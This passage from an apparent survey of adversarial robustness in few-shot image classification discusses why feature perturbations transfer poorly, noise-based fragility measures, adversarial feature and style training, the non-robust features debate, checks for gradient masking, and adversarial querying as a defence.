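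### Why feature perturbations rarely transfer

A feature perturbation also depends on how the particular network arranges its features. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on the input can transfer between models because different models learn similar input-output behaviour. They argue that attacks on the representation usually do not transfer, because the models produce that behaviour using different internal coordinates.

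They prove this for a simple kernel regressor, which computes a score by applying a linear rule to a fixed set of features:

s(x) = w·φ(x)

One model has a vector of H features, φ(x), and weights w. A second model has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both models give every image the same score. Any pixel attack therefore affects both models equally.

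Adding the same vector δ to the features of both models changes the first score by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ), which are generally different. Suppose the first model has two features and its score depends only on the first, so that w = (1,0), and Q is a rotation by 90 degrees. Adding 1 to the first feature changes the first model's score by 1. The second model gives that feature zero weight, so its score doesn't change.

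Gupta and colleagues next let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The most damaging perturbation of a given length points along w, and the fraction of its harm that carries over to the second model is

R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Its average is 0 and its variance is 1/H. With 1,600 features, as in the small prototypical network described earlier, the typical size of R is about 0.02, so the second score changes by about 2% as much as the first. Half the time it changes in the opposite direction. By their bound, the chance that the effect exceeds 10% in either direction is below 0.07%. Gupta and colleagues write that the size of the harm falls exponentially as H grows, but their formula for its average gives a slower decline, in proportion to 1/√H. It is the chance of a large effect that falls exponentially.

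The same thing happens with a prototype head. Rotating every embedding leaves the distances between queries and prototypes unchanged, so the learner makes the same predictions, but a fixed vector added to the query now points in a different direction relative to the embeddings. An attacker who knew the rotation could restore the attack's full effect by adding Q⁻¹δ instead of δ. An attack may therefore fail to transfer just because two models use different coordinates, so the failure doesn't prove that they encode different information.

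To test the idea on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. The networks differed only in their random seed and reached about 95% accuracy. For each attack, they took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make the network assign them all to a chosen second class. They added the perturbation either to the images or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. They optimised it on one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested it on the others.

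Image perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the original ones used to compute them, or slightly worse. Activation perturbations worked on the original networks but had little or no effect on new ones. The exception was layer 1, where some attacks transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much. Raising the budget made the activation attacks stronger on the original networks but didn't improve transfer, and neither did optimising on more networks.

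The large perturbation budgets make this contrast somewhat less informative for ordinary pixel attacks. Gupta and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 to 1.0. If colour values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest is about eight times the usual limit of 8/255. Changes this large may let an attacker draw recognisable parts of the target class onto the image, and any good classifier would respond to those.

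The theory also doesn't imply that every attack on pixels transfers. It assumes two models that agree on every possible image, including attacked ones, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Poisoned support images and label-free attacks computed on the input change only pixels, but both often failed on a different encoder, possibly because the same pixel changes move its embeddings differently.

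Gupta and colleagues found, in tests on language and vision-language models, that representation-space attacks transferred when the models' internal representations were closely aligned. Few-shot learners that share a frozen encoder are an extreme case, since their embeddings are identical. A feature perturbation computed for one learner has the same direction in the others, and only the positions of their prototypes determine whether it causes an error.

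### Measuring fragility with noise

Random noise is a simpler feature perturbation, and it needs no gradient. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, uses it to compare representations that a linear probe already separates almost perfectly. The method trains a linear probe on a layer's clean activations h, adds Gaussian noise to the test activations and finds the critical noise level:

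σ* = the smallest σ for which A(h + e) < 0.6, with e drawn from N(0, σ²I)

A is the accuracy of the trained probe on a two-class task, where guessing would give 0.5. The first version used noise levels of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and a later one went up to 100. A representation with a low σ* is fragile.

Critical noise is closely related to the margin. Suppose every test point lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary, at a distance of 1. Noise with standard deviation σ in each feature moves a point towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with the same standard deviation, and accuracy falls to 60% when σ is about 3.95. In an embedding of 1,600 numbers, noise of that strength typically has a length of about 158, whereas a deliberate shift of just over 1 towards the boundary would misclassify every point. Fragility therefore measures the average effect of random noise, and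 a high σ* does not rule out great weakness under attack. Fragility also provides no guarantee, unlike randomised smoothing, which obtains one by adding noise to the input and averaging the resulting embeddings.

Reblitz-Richardson tested the measure on training checkpoints of the OLMo language models, not on few-shot image learners. One probe distinguished sentences with morally loaded words from neutral ones. Its average accuracy across the 16 layers of a small model was 94.2% after 4,000 training steps and 95.3% after 36,000. Over the same period, σ* fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which suggests the representation kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off.

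Most of that change disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size at each checkpoint. This control was better because multiplying all activations by ten also makes σ* ten times larger, just as it inflates the margin. After rescaling, average σ* barely changed, going from 13.8 to 15.0. At the last checkpoint, the late layers had tolerated about seven times as much noise as the early ones, but after rescaling they tolerated only about twice as much. The raw figures mainly reflected the larger activations in the later layers. The same problem can distort any comparison of early and late layers in an image encoder, unless the researcher scales the perturbation to each layer.

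One result still held after the correction, though it was weaker. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of the same checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on writing by Darwin. The probe's best accuracy was 74% or 75% for each copy. After rescaling, σ* was 1.37 for the copy trained on repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The estimated gap between the copies trained on statements and on stories was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91. This suggests that critical noise can distinguish models with nearly the same probe accuracy, but the evidence is one small comparison whose interval barely excludes zero.

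### Training on adversarial feature maps

Feature perturbations can also be used for training. It then matters less whether a real image could produce them, because the aim is an encoder that works well on new classes rather than a realistic attack.

Shen, Shi and Sun (2019), in *Learning from Adversarial Features for Few-Shot Classification*, wanted to stop an encoder from relying on one conspicuous part of an object, such as a dog's head. Their encoder produces a feature vector at each location of an 8-by-8 grid. Ordinarily the network averages the 64 vectors, giving each a weight of 1/64. Shen and colleagues change these weights during training:

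1. Average the vectors as usual and compute the classifier's probabilities for the training classes.
2. Measure the entropy of these probabilities, which is highest when the classifier is most uncertain.
3. Compute the gradient of the entropy with respect to the 64 weights, and move the weights a short way along it.
4. Combine the vectors with the new weights, and train the network to classify the result correctly.

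The perturbation lowers the weights of locations that made the classifier confident and raises others, so the encoder has to learn to use evidence from elsewhere in the image. Every altered embedding is a weighted sum of vectors computed from the image, which confines the perturbation to at most 64 directions. At test time the network returns to the plain average.

On 5-way mini-ImageNet tasks, adversarial weights raised accuracy from 58.2% to 61.6% with one shot and from 74.1% to 77.0% with five. The full method, which also trains the classifier on a second, deeper set of features, reached 63.3% and 78.7%. The deeper features made almost no difference without the adversarial weights. On Tiered-ImageNet, which has many more training classes, the adversarial weights added only about 1.8 points to the version with deeper features. Shen and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to less overfitting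 on the larger dataset.

They also increased the change in the weights after training. Accuracy dropped sharply in the ordinary networks and stayed fairly stable in those trained on adversarial features. This test used the training images and the same kind of perturbation used in training, so it does not measure robustness to altered pixels or robustness on new classes.

### Style perturbations and unfamiliar image domains

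A few-shot learner trained on everyday photographs often does badly on X-rays or satellite images. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (Hu, 2022) addresses this by altering features until they look as if they came from a different dataset, then training the encoder to reduce the difference. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *StyleAdv*, alter only two numbers in each channel of a feature map, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its values across the image. These statistics carry much of an image's visual style, such as its colouring and texture. Replacing them while keeping the spatial pattern gives

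F′ = σ′(F − μ)/σ + μ′

If half of a channel's values are 1 and half are 3, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. Raising the mean and standard deviation by 0.08 each leaves the low values at 1 and moves the high ones to 3.16, so the same locations remain high and low.

StyleAdv trains on one few-shot task at a time. Its encoder has three blocks, and each training step works as follows:

1. Pass the images through the first block and compute μ and σ for every channel. Add a little random noise to both.
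2. Using an ordinary classifier over all the training classes, compute how the classification loss changes with μ and σ. Move each by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, as FGSM does with pixels. The step is 0.8, 0.08 or 0.008, chosen at random.
3. Rebuild the feature map with the new style and pass it to the second block. Attack the style there, then do the same in the third block. Each attack starts from features that the earlier changes have already affected.
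4. Solve the few-shot task with both the original and the altered features. Update the network to reduce both few-shot losses, the disagreement between the two sets of predictions, and the ordinary classifier's loss.

The training step sometimes skips an attack at random. At test time the learner uses unaltered features.

Fu and colleagues trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on eight other datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions, satellite images, crop diseases, birds, cars, places and plants. Their main learner combined a small ResNet-10 encoder with a graph neural network head, which compares the support and query embeddings by passing information between them. They also tried the same training scheme with attacks on pixels or on whole features, and with random noise added to the style.

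| Perturbation in training | Eight datasets, 1-shot | Eight datasets, 5-shot | Crop diseases, 5-shot | Chest X-rays, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 58.8% | 88.0% | 25.3% |
| Random noise on style | 45.1% | 59.8% | 89.7% | 25.0% |
| Attack on pixels | 47.0% | 61.1% | 90.3% | 24.9% |
| Attack on features | 46.5% | 62.1% | 91.7% | 25.6% |
| Attack on style | 48.1% | 63.8% | 93.7% | 26.1% |

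*Accuracy on unaltered images in 5-way tasks. The first two columns are averages.*

Attacking the style improved average accuracy by 4.5 points with one shot and 4.9 with five. Random noise accounted for about a third of the first gain and a fifth of the second, so choosing the direction by gradient clearly helped. The advantage over other attacks was smaller, at 1.1 to 2.6 points. On chest X-rays, no method did much better than the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that a change of style isn't the main obstacle there.

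An earlier method from the same team, wave-SAN, swaps styles between real training images. It averaged 47.4% and 62.1%, and it beat StyleAdv on birds. StyleAdv also worked with a pretrained vision transformer and a prototype head, averaging 57.8% on one-shot tasks. PMF, a rival method, averaged 55.5% with the same encoder and fine-tuned it on each new task, which StyleAdv did not do in this comparison.

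Later methods also attack style but compute the attack differently. *SVasP* (2024) combines style gradients from several crops of an image and pushes the altered features away from the training domain. *SRasP* (2026) first adjusts each crop's gradient based on how closely it matches the gradient for the whole image.

Fu and colleagues use "robust" to mean robust to changes in visual style. Their model improves clean accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, but this is not evidence that it resists pixel attacks. A pixel attack can rearrange the values within a channel without changing their mean or standard deviation, and training against style changes never exposes the network to such a rearrangement.

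## What the attacks show about learned representations

A query attack that reduces accuracy to 0% shows that a few-shot learner is fragile, but the cause could be the encoder, the head, the way the learner adapts or the small number of examples. Researchers can narrow this down by changing only one of these and repeating the attack.

### Swapping encoders, heads and adaptation rules

Goldblum and colleagues tested three heads on ordinarily trained encoders, and all three, including MetaOptNet's wide-margin SVM, scored 0.00% under query attack. The test can't rank the heads because they tied at zero, but a smaller attack budget might have separated them. Each learner had also trained its own encoder, so the comparison varied both the encoder and the head.

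MAML allows a cleaner test because a researcher can vary its starting weights and its adaptation separately. They can change the starting weights through adversarial querying, which attacks the query images during meta-training, and change the adaptation by attacking the support images while MAML learns a new task.

| Meta-training | Adaptation to the new task | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
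| Ordinary | Ordinary | 60.25% | 0.03% |
| Ordinary | On attacked support images | 32.45% | 1.55% |
| Adversarial querying | Ordinary | 33.45% | 23.07% |
| Adversarial querying | On attacked support images | 33.03% | 23.29% |

*MAML on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks.*

Changing the starting weights raised accuracy under attack by about 22 or 23 points, while changing the adaptation raised it by 1.5 points at most. The two middle rows have nearly the same clean accuracy, so a general loss of accuracy doesn't explain the difference between them under attack. Robustness depended mainly on what the network had learned before it saw the task. The experiment doesn't show whether a longer adaptation could do more, since MAML took only ten gradient steps on 25 images. It also doesn't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the last layer, because MAML meta-trains both.

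In another test, Goldblum and colleagues retrained only the last layer of adversarially queried MAML on each task. Clean accuracy rose from 33.45% to 40.06%, and accuracy under attack rose from 23.07% to 25.15%. They conclude that the encoder should stay fixed during adaptation, and cite earlier work on transfer learning in which retraining the early layers destroyed robustness. But they had also meta-trained this model with last-layer adaptation, so its encoder differed from the original model's. Adapting the same weights both ways would isolate the effect. The share of correctly classified queries that stayed correct under attack fell from 69% to 63%, so the gain under attack may come from higher clean accuracy rather than greater robustness.

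They then compared heads on encoders of the same design, using adversarial querying for all of them.

| Head | Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (R2-D2) | 20.59% | 31.52% | 32.33% | 44.80% |
| SVM (MetaOptNet) | 18.81% | 24.68% | 29.57% | 41.90% |
| Prototypes | 18.24% | 28.39% | 26.48% | 40.59% |

*Accuracy under attack with R2-D2's encoder design.*

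Ridge regression beat the SVM by 1.8 to 6.8 points, and Goldblum and colleagues credit the head for R2-D2's greater robustness. But each encoder was trained with its own head, so the encoders had different weights despite sharing an architecture, and ridge regression may have done better by producing a better encoder. Prototypes beat the SVM by 3.7 points on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, although Goldblum and colleagues write that prototypes did worse than both other heads. Their error estimates cover the sampling of test queries but not the variation between training runs, so retraining the models could change the smaller gaps.

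Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, removed this confound by fitting different heads to one frozen encoder. They trained a ResNet-18 on attacked images of the 64 mini-ImageNet training classes and compared three heads on new classes:

- A linear classifier fitted to the support embeddings.
- Distribution calibration, which estimates a Gaussian cloud for each new class with the help of similar training classes, draws artificial embeddings from it and fits a logistic regression to them.
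- A calibrated nearest-centroid rule, which averages each support embedding with the means of the two most similar training classes and then compares directions.

On 5-shot tasks, clean accuracy was 59.3%, 58.0% and 58.2% respectively, and accuracy under attack was 28.0%, 14.0% and 30.4%. Distribution calibration halved the linear classifier's accuracy under attack while lowering its clean accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suspect that its logistic regression fits the artificial embeddings too closely, since these represent only unaltered images. They didn't vary the sampling and the fitting separately, so this remains a guess. Training the linear classifier on attacked support images didn't help. Its one-shot accuracy under attack was about 19%, compared with 19.6% when it was trained on clean ones.

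The encoder appears to be the main source of fragility, because no head or adaptation rule made an ordinary encoder robust. But the head can still remove much of the robustness that a better encoder provides. This is consistent with the geometry, since the encoder determines how far an attack moves the embedding and the head determines how far the embedding must move to change the prediction.

### Fragility and the number of examples

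A score of 0% under attack doesn't show that few-shot learners are fragile because they have so few examples, since ordinary classifiers can also fall to 0%. Data scarcity is another common explanation for their fragility, and *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025), for instance, states that it makes them more vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked an ordinarily trained classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They changed each colour value by at most 4/255, half the usual limit, and accuracy still fell to 0.00%. The DINOv2 classifier that Pulfer and colleagues attacked also fell to 0.0%, although they had trained its head on a full dataset.

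Scarcity has a clearer effect on support attacks, because each altered example counts for more when there are fewer of them.

In tests by Goldblum and colleagues, extra shots mainly made few-shot learners more accurate and did little to raise the share of correct answers that survived query attacks. With adversarial querying, R2-D2's clean accuracy on mini-ImageNet rose from 37.9% with one shot to 57.9% with five. Its accuracy under attack rose from 20.6% to 31.5%, so about 54% of its correct answers survived in both cases. Across the three learners and two datasets tested, this share rose by at most about four points.

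The type of image made a much larger difference. With the same five shots, ordinarily trained MAML withstood most attacks on Omniglot but almost none on mini-ImageNet, so a shortage of examples is not enough to cause a collapse.

More examples may help more when they also train the encoder. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapts CLIP on attacked support images and reports that extra shots improved robust accuracy disproportionately. In the mildest training setting, the average loss of clean accuracy was as much as 22.6 points with one shot but only 2.2 points with 16. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) trains a model's prompts on attacked images and reports that the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy rose from 20.0% with one shot to 24.8% with four and 30.1% with 16. This is weaker evidence, because the mean would also rise if only clean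 accuracy improved. Both results suggest that scarce data makes robustness harder to learn, but they do not show that scarcity causes the fragility of ordinary learners.

Separating the two causes would take three comparisons:

1. Keep the encoder and the classes fixed, and increase the support set from one example per class to several hundred. If scarcity causes the fragility, it should take a larger budget to change a correct prediction as examples are added.
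2. Keep the support set fixed, and vary how the encoder was trained, including the number of training images and whether they were attacked.
3. Use the same encoder and number of shots on classes from its training set and on new ones. This would show whether unfamiliar classes are more fragile than familiar ones with equally few examples.

Each comparison should keep the number of classes constant, because every additional class gives the attacker another boundary it could cross. It should also measure the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each query, because accuracy at a single large budget may be 0% in every condition. Goldblum and colleagues' results cover part of the first comparison, but only for one and five shots.

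### Non-robust features

Encoders may be the main problem, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation of why ordinary training makes them fragile. It argues that images contain patterns that do predict the correct class but that a small change can reverse. An ordinary network learns these patterns because they improve its accuracy.

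To make this precise, take a two-class task with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, as Goh (2019) explains in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Its usefulness is its correlation with the label, and its robust usefulness is what remains after the worst change δ within the budget:

usefulness = E[y · f(x)]

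robust usefulness = E[min y · f(x + δ)], with the minimum taken over δ

Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.9, but an attacker can lower y · f(x) by 2 on every image. Its robust usefulness is −1.1, so under attack it points to the wrong class. A second feature has a usefulness of only 0.6, but an attacker can lower it by just 0.1, so its robust usefulness is 0.5. A network trained for accuracy will use both features and may rely more on the first.

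Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, summarise the two main pieces of evidence. One is that a network trained on adversarial examples can classify unaltered images. The examples carry the label of the class that the attack aimed for, so most look mislabelled to a person, yet the network learns something from them that also holds for real images. The other comes from datasets built to contain only some of the features:

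1. Pass a training image x through an existing network and record its representation g(x).
2. Take an unrelated image or random noise, and change its pixels until its representation is close to g(x).
3. Give the new image the label of x, and repeat for the whole dataset.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

If the existing network was trained adversarially, the new images should contain mostly robust features, and networks trained on them acquired some robustness. If it was trained in the ordinary way, the new images look meaningless to people, but a network trained on them still learned to classify real images.

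This account would fit few-shot learners well. An encoder trained on 64 classes keeps whatever features separated them. If some of those features are non-robust but still distinguish new classes, the prototypes of the new classes will differ along them. An attacker can then push a query along those features, no matter which head compares the embeddings.

Critics have narrowed the account without overturning it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit errors in a particular classifier and don't reflect any pattern in the data. These can exist alongside adversarial examples that do reflect such patterns. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that adversarial examples also contain faint robust cues, which could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in one of the training experiments. *Adversarial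 Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that initially sceptical researchers replicated and extended most of the findings.

Li and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They trained encoders on the robust and non-robust datasets with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels: matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each encoder and compared its accuracy with the accuracy they got from an encoder trained on natural images. On CIFAR-10, encoders trained on the robust dataset reached at least 79% of that accuracy with every method, while those trained on the non-robust dataset reached as little as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning and not "real" features. This conclusion depends on their definition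 of a real feature, which must work with every training method. A pattern can predict labels in real photographs even if it doesn't help a network fill in hidden patches.

Training on images with robust features was not enough to make networks robust. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, with a perturbation size of 4/255, a network with ordinary supervised training on such images kept only 3.5% accuracy, and a self-supervised one kept 0.2%.

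The transfer results may matter for learners built on foundation models, many of which use self-supervised encoders. Attacks transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks, even when the architecture was the same. If non-robust features explain this, two encoders may need both similar training data and the same training method to have the same weaknesses.

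*Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) builds on this account, defining a robust feature as one that predicts the label and whose embedding changes little under attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

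There appears to be no direct test on few-shot encoders. The closest evidence is the swap attack by Oldewage and colleagues, in which support images altered using one encoder also harmed a learner with a different encoder. This suggests that both encoders respond to some of what the attack added, but the budgets were large enough for the changes to include robust features too. One could test this properly by building a non-robust dataset from a meta-trained encoder, training a second encoder on it, and checking whether the second encoder can separate new classes in real photographs.

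### Comparing directions of sensitivity

Two encoders can be equally accurate and still rely on different features. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) developed a way to check this for models that predict brain activity. Each model consists of a frozen image network and a ridge regression that predicts how strongly voxels, which are small regions of the brain, respond to a picture. This structure resembles that of R2-D2, but the regression was trained on 485 images. The brain scans came from four people and covered areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes.

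The 14 standard networks predicted the responses about equally well. But changes to the images too slight for people to notice greatly altered the predictions, while random noise of the same size had little effect. McNeal and Ratan Murty then computed a one-step attack on each model and tried it on the others, and the attacks rarely transferred between standard networks.

A one-step attack follows only the steepest direction, so they also compared whole sets of sensitive directions. For one image and 50 voxels, the Jacobian J has 50 rows and 150,528 columns, one for each colour value. Its singular value decomposition gives 50 perpendicular directions in pixel space, ordered by how strongly a small step along them changes the predictions. These directions span the model's perturbation subspace. McNeal and Ratan Murty compared the subspaces of two models A and B in three ways, each giving a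 number from 0 to 1:

- *Leading directions:* the absolute cosine of the angle between A's most sensitive direction and B's.
- *Projection energy:* the squared length of the part of A's most sensitive direction, itself of length 1, that lies inside B's subspace.
- *Overall overlap:* the average cosine of the principal angles. To find these, pair the two closest directions from the subspaces, then the closest directions perpendicular to those already paired, and so on.

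The measures can disagree. Suppose an image has three colour values and each subspace has two directions. A is most sensitive along (1,0,0) and then (0,1,0), while B is most sensitive along (0,1,0) and then (0.6,0,0.8). The first measure is 0 because their leading directions are perpendicular. The projection energy is 0.36, but the overall overlap is 0.8 because the subspaces share one direction exactly and their other directions have a cosine of 0.6.

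All three measures were low for pairs of standard networks, but the level expected by chance is also very low in so many dimensions. A random direction would have an average projection energy of only 50/150,528, or about 0.0003, so two models with a small overlap may still have more in common than unrelated ones. The overall overlap also gives weak sensitivities the same weight as strong ones.

Feature perturbations can fail to transfer between two networks just because the networks use different internal coordinates. Pixel perturbations avoid this problem because every model receives the same pixels. If their directions differ between models, that reflects a difference in how the models behave near a given image.

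Adversarially trained networks had more overlapping subspaces, and attacks transferred between them somewhat better. McNeal and Ratan Murty take this as a sign that robust training leads models towards shared, more brain-like features. But the standard networks had many architectures, while the robust ones were all ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, so their shared architecture could explain some of the overlap.

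Larger attacks on the robust networks made pictures look more or less face-like when the model predicted the responses of a face area, and these changes transferred well. Random noise of the same size had less effect. A fairer control would enlarge an attack from a standard network to that size, since noise is a weak attack at any size. McNeal and Ratan Murty acknowledge that only new experiments on people or animals can show whether the brain shares these sensitivities.

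The same method would work for few-shot learners, with class scores in place of voxel responses. It could show whether two encoders with equal clean accuracy have the same weaknesses, which affects how well an attack on one is likely to transfer to the other.

### Checking a robustness claim

A high score under attack needs more scrutiny than a low one, because it may only mean that the attack was poor. If an attack stays within its budget and reduces accuracy to 0%, the altered images prove that the model fails.

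Gradient masking is a common reason that a model looks robust when it isn't. The model has adversarial examples nearby, but its gradients don't lead to them. This can happen by accident with a prototype head. If a query's squared distance to the correct prototype is 200 less than to any other, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss is then 0, so PGD stays at its random starting point. An attack on the difference between the two distances would still have a gradient to follow.

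The following checks, in this order, catch most such mistakes:

1. **Fix the conditions.** State the budget, which images the attacker can alter and whether the attacker knows the support set. Check that the altered images stay within the budget, and report clean accuracy as well. For a support attack, measure the damage on queries that the attack didn't use.
2. **Strengthen the attack until accuracy stops falling.** Use more steps, more random starts and a different loss. Subramanya and Pirsiavash went from 20 to 200 PGD steps, and one-shot accuracy barely changed, from 25.3% to 25.1%. More steps of one attack are not enough, however. Li and colleagues measured 14.4% with 1,000 steps of PGD and 12.4% with AutoAttack on the same kind of model.
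3. **Raise the budget.** Accuracy should eventually collapse, since a large enough change can erase the image. Subramanya and Pirsiavash raised the budget to 128/255 and saw accuracy fall to zero. If it levels off well above zero, the attack isn't working.
4. **Try transferred attacks.** An attack with full access should do at least as much damage as one computed on another model. If it does less, suspect masked gradients. Adversarially queried R2-D2 passed this check on CIFAR-FS, with 44.8% accuracy under direct PGD and 59.7% under attacks from a separate ResNet-12. A related check was less tidy. With 20 random starts, Goldblum and colleagues report 46.6%, although extra starts should only lower accuracy, so the two PGD figures probably come from different models or settings.
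5. **Replace any step that blocks gradients.** For a nearest-neighbour head, train a smooth substitute, as Khan and Krawczyk did for their anomaly detector. Check that its outputs follow the real scores on new images, then measure the attack's success on the real head.
6. **Attack the complete defence.** Compute gradients through every added component, and average them over any random choices. This adaptive attack should be at least as strong as one that ignores the defence. If it is weaker, as it was for Khan and Krawczyk on VisA, improve it before trusting the score.
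7. **Keep the worst result for each query.** Count a prediction as robust only if it survived every attack.

A model that passes all these checks could still fail against an untried attack, because only a certificate rules out every attack within the budget.

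## Training the encoder against attacks

Ordinary encoders fail under query attack whichever head the learner uses, so most defences change how the encoder is trained. They usually start with adversarial training, the standard defence for ordinary classifiers. At every training step, PGD alters the images to raise the loss, and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. With a few-shot learner, researchers also have to decide whether to attack the support images, the queries or both. A longer-running dispute is whether the encoder needs to be trained on few-shot tasks or can learn to classify all its training classes at once.

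### Adversarial querying

In adversarial querying, Goldblum and colleagues attack only the queries, and only during meta-training. Let θ be the shared weights and A(θ, S) the weights after the learner has adapted to a support set S. Training then solves

minimise E[ max L(F(x + δ; A(θ, S)), y) ] over θ

where F is the network, the maximum runs over every perturbation δ within the budget, and the average E runs over tasks drawn from the training classes. One training step works as follows:

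1. Draw a batch of tasks, each with a support set and queries.
2. Adapt the learner to the unaltered support images (the inner loop).
3. Hold the adapted learner fixed and run PGD on the queries to raise its loss.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked queries and send the gradient back through the adaptation step to θ (the outer loop).

In a prototypical network, the gradient in the last step reaches the encoder through both the embeddings of the attacked queries and the prototypes computed from the clean support images. At test time the learner adapts to clean support images as usual, so the defence adds no work after training.

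The table shows the method's benefits and drawbacks on 5-shot tasks. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary meta-training first, then the figure for adversarial querying.

| Learner | Mini-ImageNet, clean | Mini-ImageNet, under attack | CIFAR-FS, clean | CIFAR-FS, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 70.23 → 52.04% | 0.00 → 27.99% | 79.66 → 63.53% | 0.00 → 40.11% |
| R2-D2 | 73.02 → 57.87% | 0.00 → 31.52% | 82.81 → 69.25% | 0.00 → 44.80% |
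| MetaOptNet | 78.12 → 60.71% | 0.00 → 28.08% | 84.11 → 71.07% | 0.00 → 43.79% |

*The attack is 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.*

The learners' clean accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points. On Omniglot, which was again easier, MAML's clean accuracy stayed at about 97% while its accuracy under attack rose from 82.3% to 95.9%.

The baseline for these robust accuracies is 20%, because a rule that gave every image in a 5-way task the same label would score that under any attack. With one shot on mini-ImageNet, the three learners in the table scored between 17.7% and 20.6% under attack, about the same as the baseline or worse, though they classified 33% to 44% of unaltered queries correctly. MAML's clean accuracy was lower still, at 21.4%. The 5-shot results are clearly above the baseline. R2-D2's 5-shot robust accuracy on mini-ImageNet fell only from 31.5% to 30.3% when Goldblum and colleagues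 ran PGD from 20 random starts.

An attack of n steps multiplies the number of gradient computations in training by up to n + 1. The measured slowdown was smaller, probably because step 3 doesn't repeat the adaptation. On four graphics cards, an epoch took 1.4 times as long for prototypical networks, 2.7 times as long for R2-D2 and 4.7 times as long for MetaOptNet. Over 60 epochs, that comes to about 4, 11 and 93 hours, respectively.

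Goldblum and colleagues also looked for a defence that needs less computation and cleans the query without changing the encoder. They tried DefenseGAN, which replaces an image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, and a method that removes fine noise and then sharpens the result with a superresolution network. On CIFAR-FS, an ordinary R2-D2 had an accuracy under attack of 28.1% with DefenseGAN and 23.0% with the superresolution method, and both lowered its clean accuracy to 35.2%. Adversarial querying did far better on both measures.

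### Attacking the support images too

The outer loop measures the query loss, which represents performance at test time. Attacking the query images and leaving the support images alone therefore trains directly for robust accuracy. Attacking only the support images would train the learner to cope with altered examples when classifying clean queries. Attacking both is possible but doubles the number of attacks in training.

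Goldblum and colleagues tried this with MAML. They also reimplemented ADML (adversarial meta-learning), which Yin, Tang and colleagues introduced in 2018 as the first attempt to make a meta-learner robust. ADML builds on MAML and uses the one-step FGSM attack to generate its adversarial examples.

| Training | Omniglot, 5-shot | Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries attacked | 97.3 / 95.9% | 21.4 / 17.9% | 33.5 / 23.1% |
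| Queries and support attacked | 95.6 / 77.7% | 22.4 / 19.1% | 30.0 / 22.6% |
| ADML | 97.3 / 94.2% | 26.7 / 16.6% | 47.8 / 18.5% |

*Clean accuracy and accuracy under query attack for MAML, adapted to clean support images.*

Attacking both the support and query images during training helped only on 1-shot mini-ImageNet, where neither version did better than always giving the same answer. On Omniglot it lowered accuracy considerably, because the learner had come to depend on attacked support images. When MAML also attacked its own support images at test time, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 95.7%, but this makes every adaptation slower. All these tests attack the queries, so they don't show whether either kind of training protects a learner when an outsider has altered its support images.

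Goldblum and colleagues' claim that adversarial querying beats ADML on both clean and robust accuracy holds when they use it with R2-D2, but not when both methods use MAML. In that case, ADML was 14 points more accurate on clean 5-shot mini-ImageNet and 4.6 points less accurate under attack, so the choice depends on how often a user expects attacks. The clearer advantage of adversarial querying is that it works with any head, whereas ADML is tied to MAML.

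A way to adjust this balance already existed for ordinary classifiers. The TRADES loss adds a penalty for changing the prediction to the usual loss on the clean image:

L(x, y) + (1/λ) · max D(p(x), p(x + δ))

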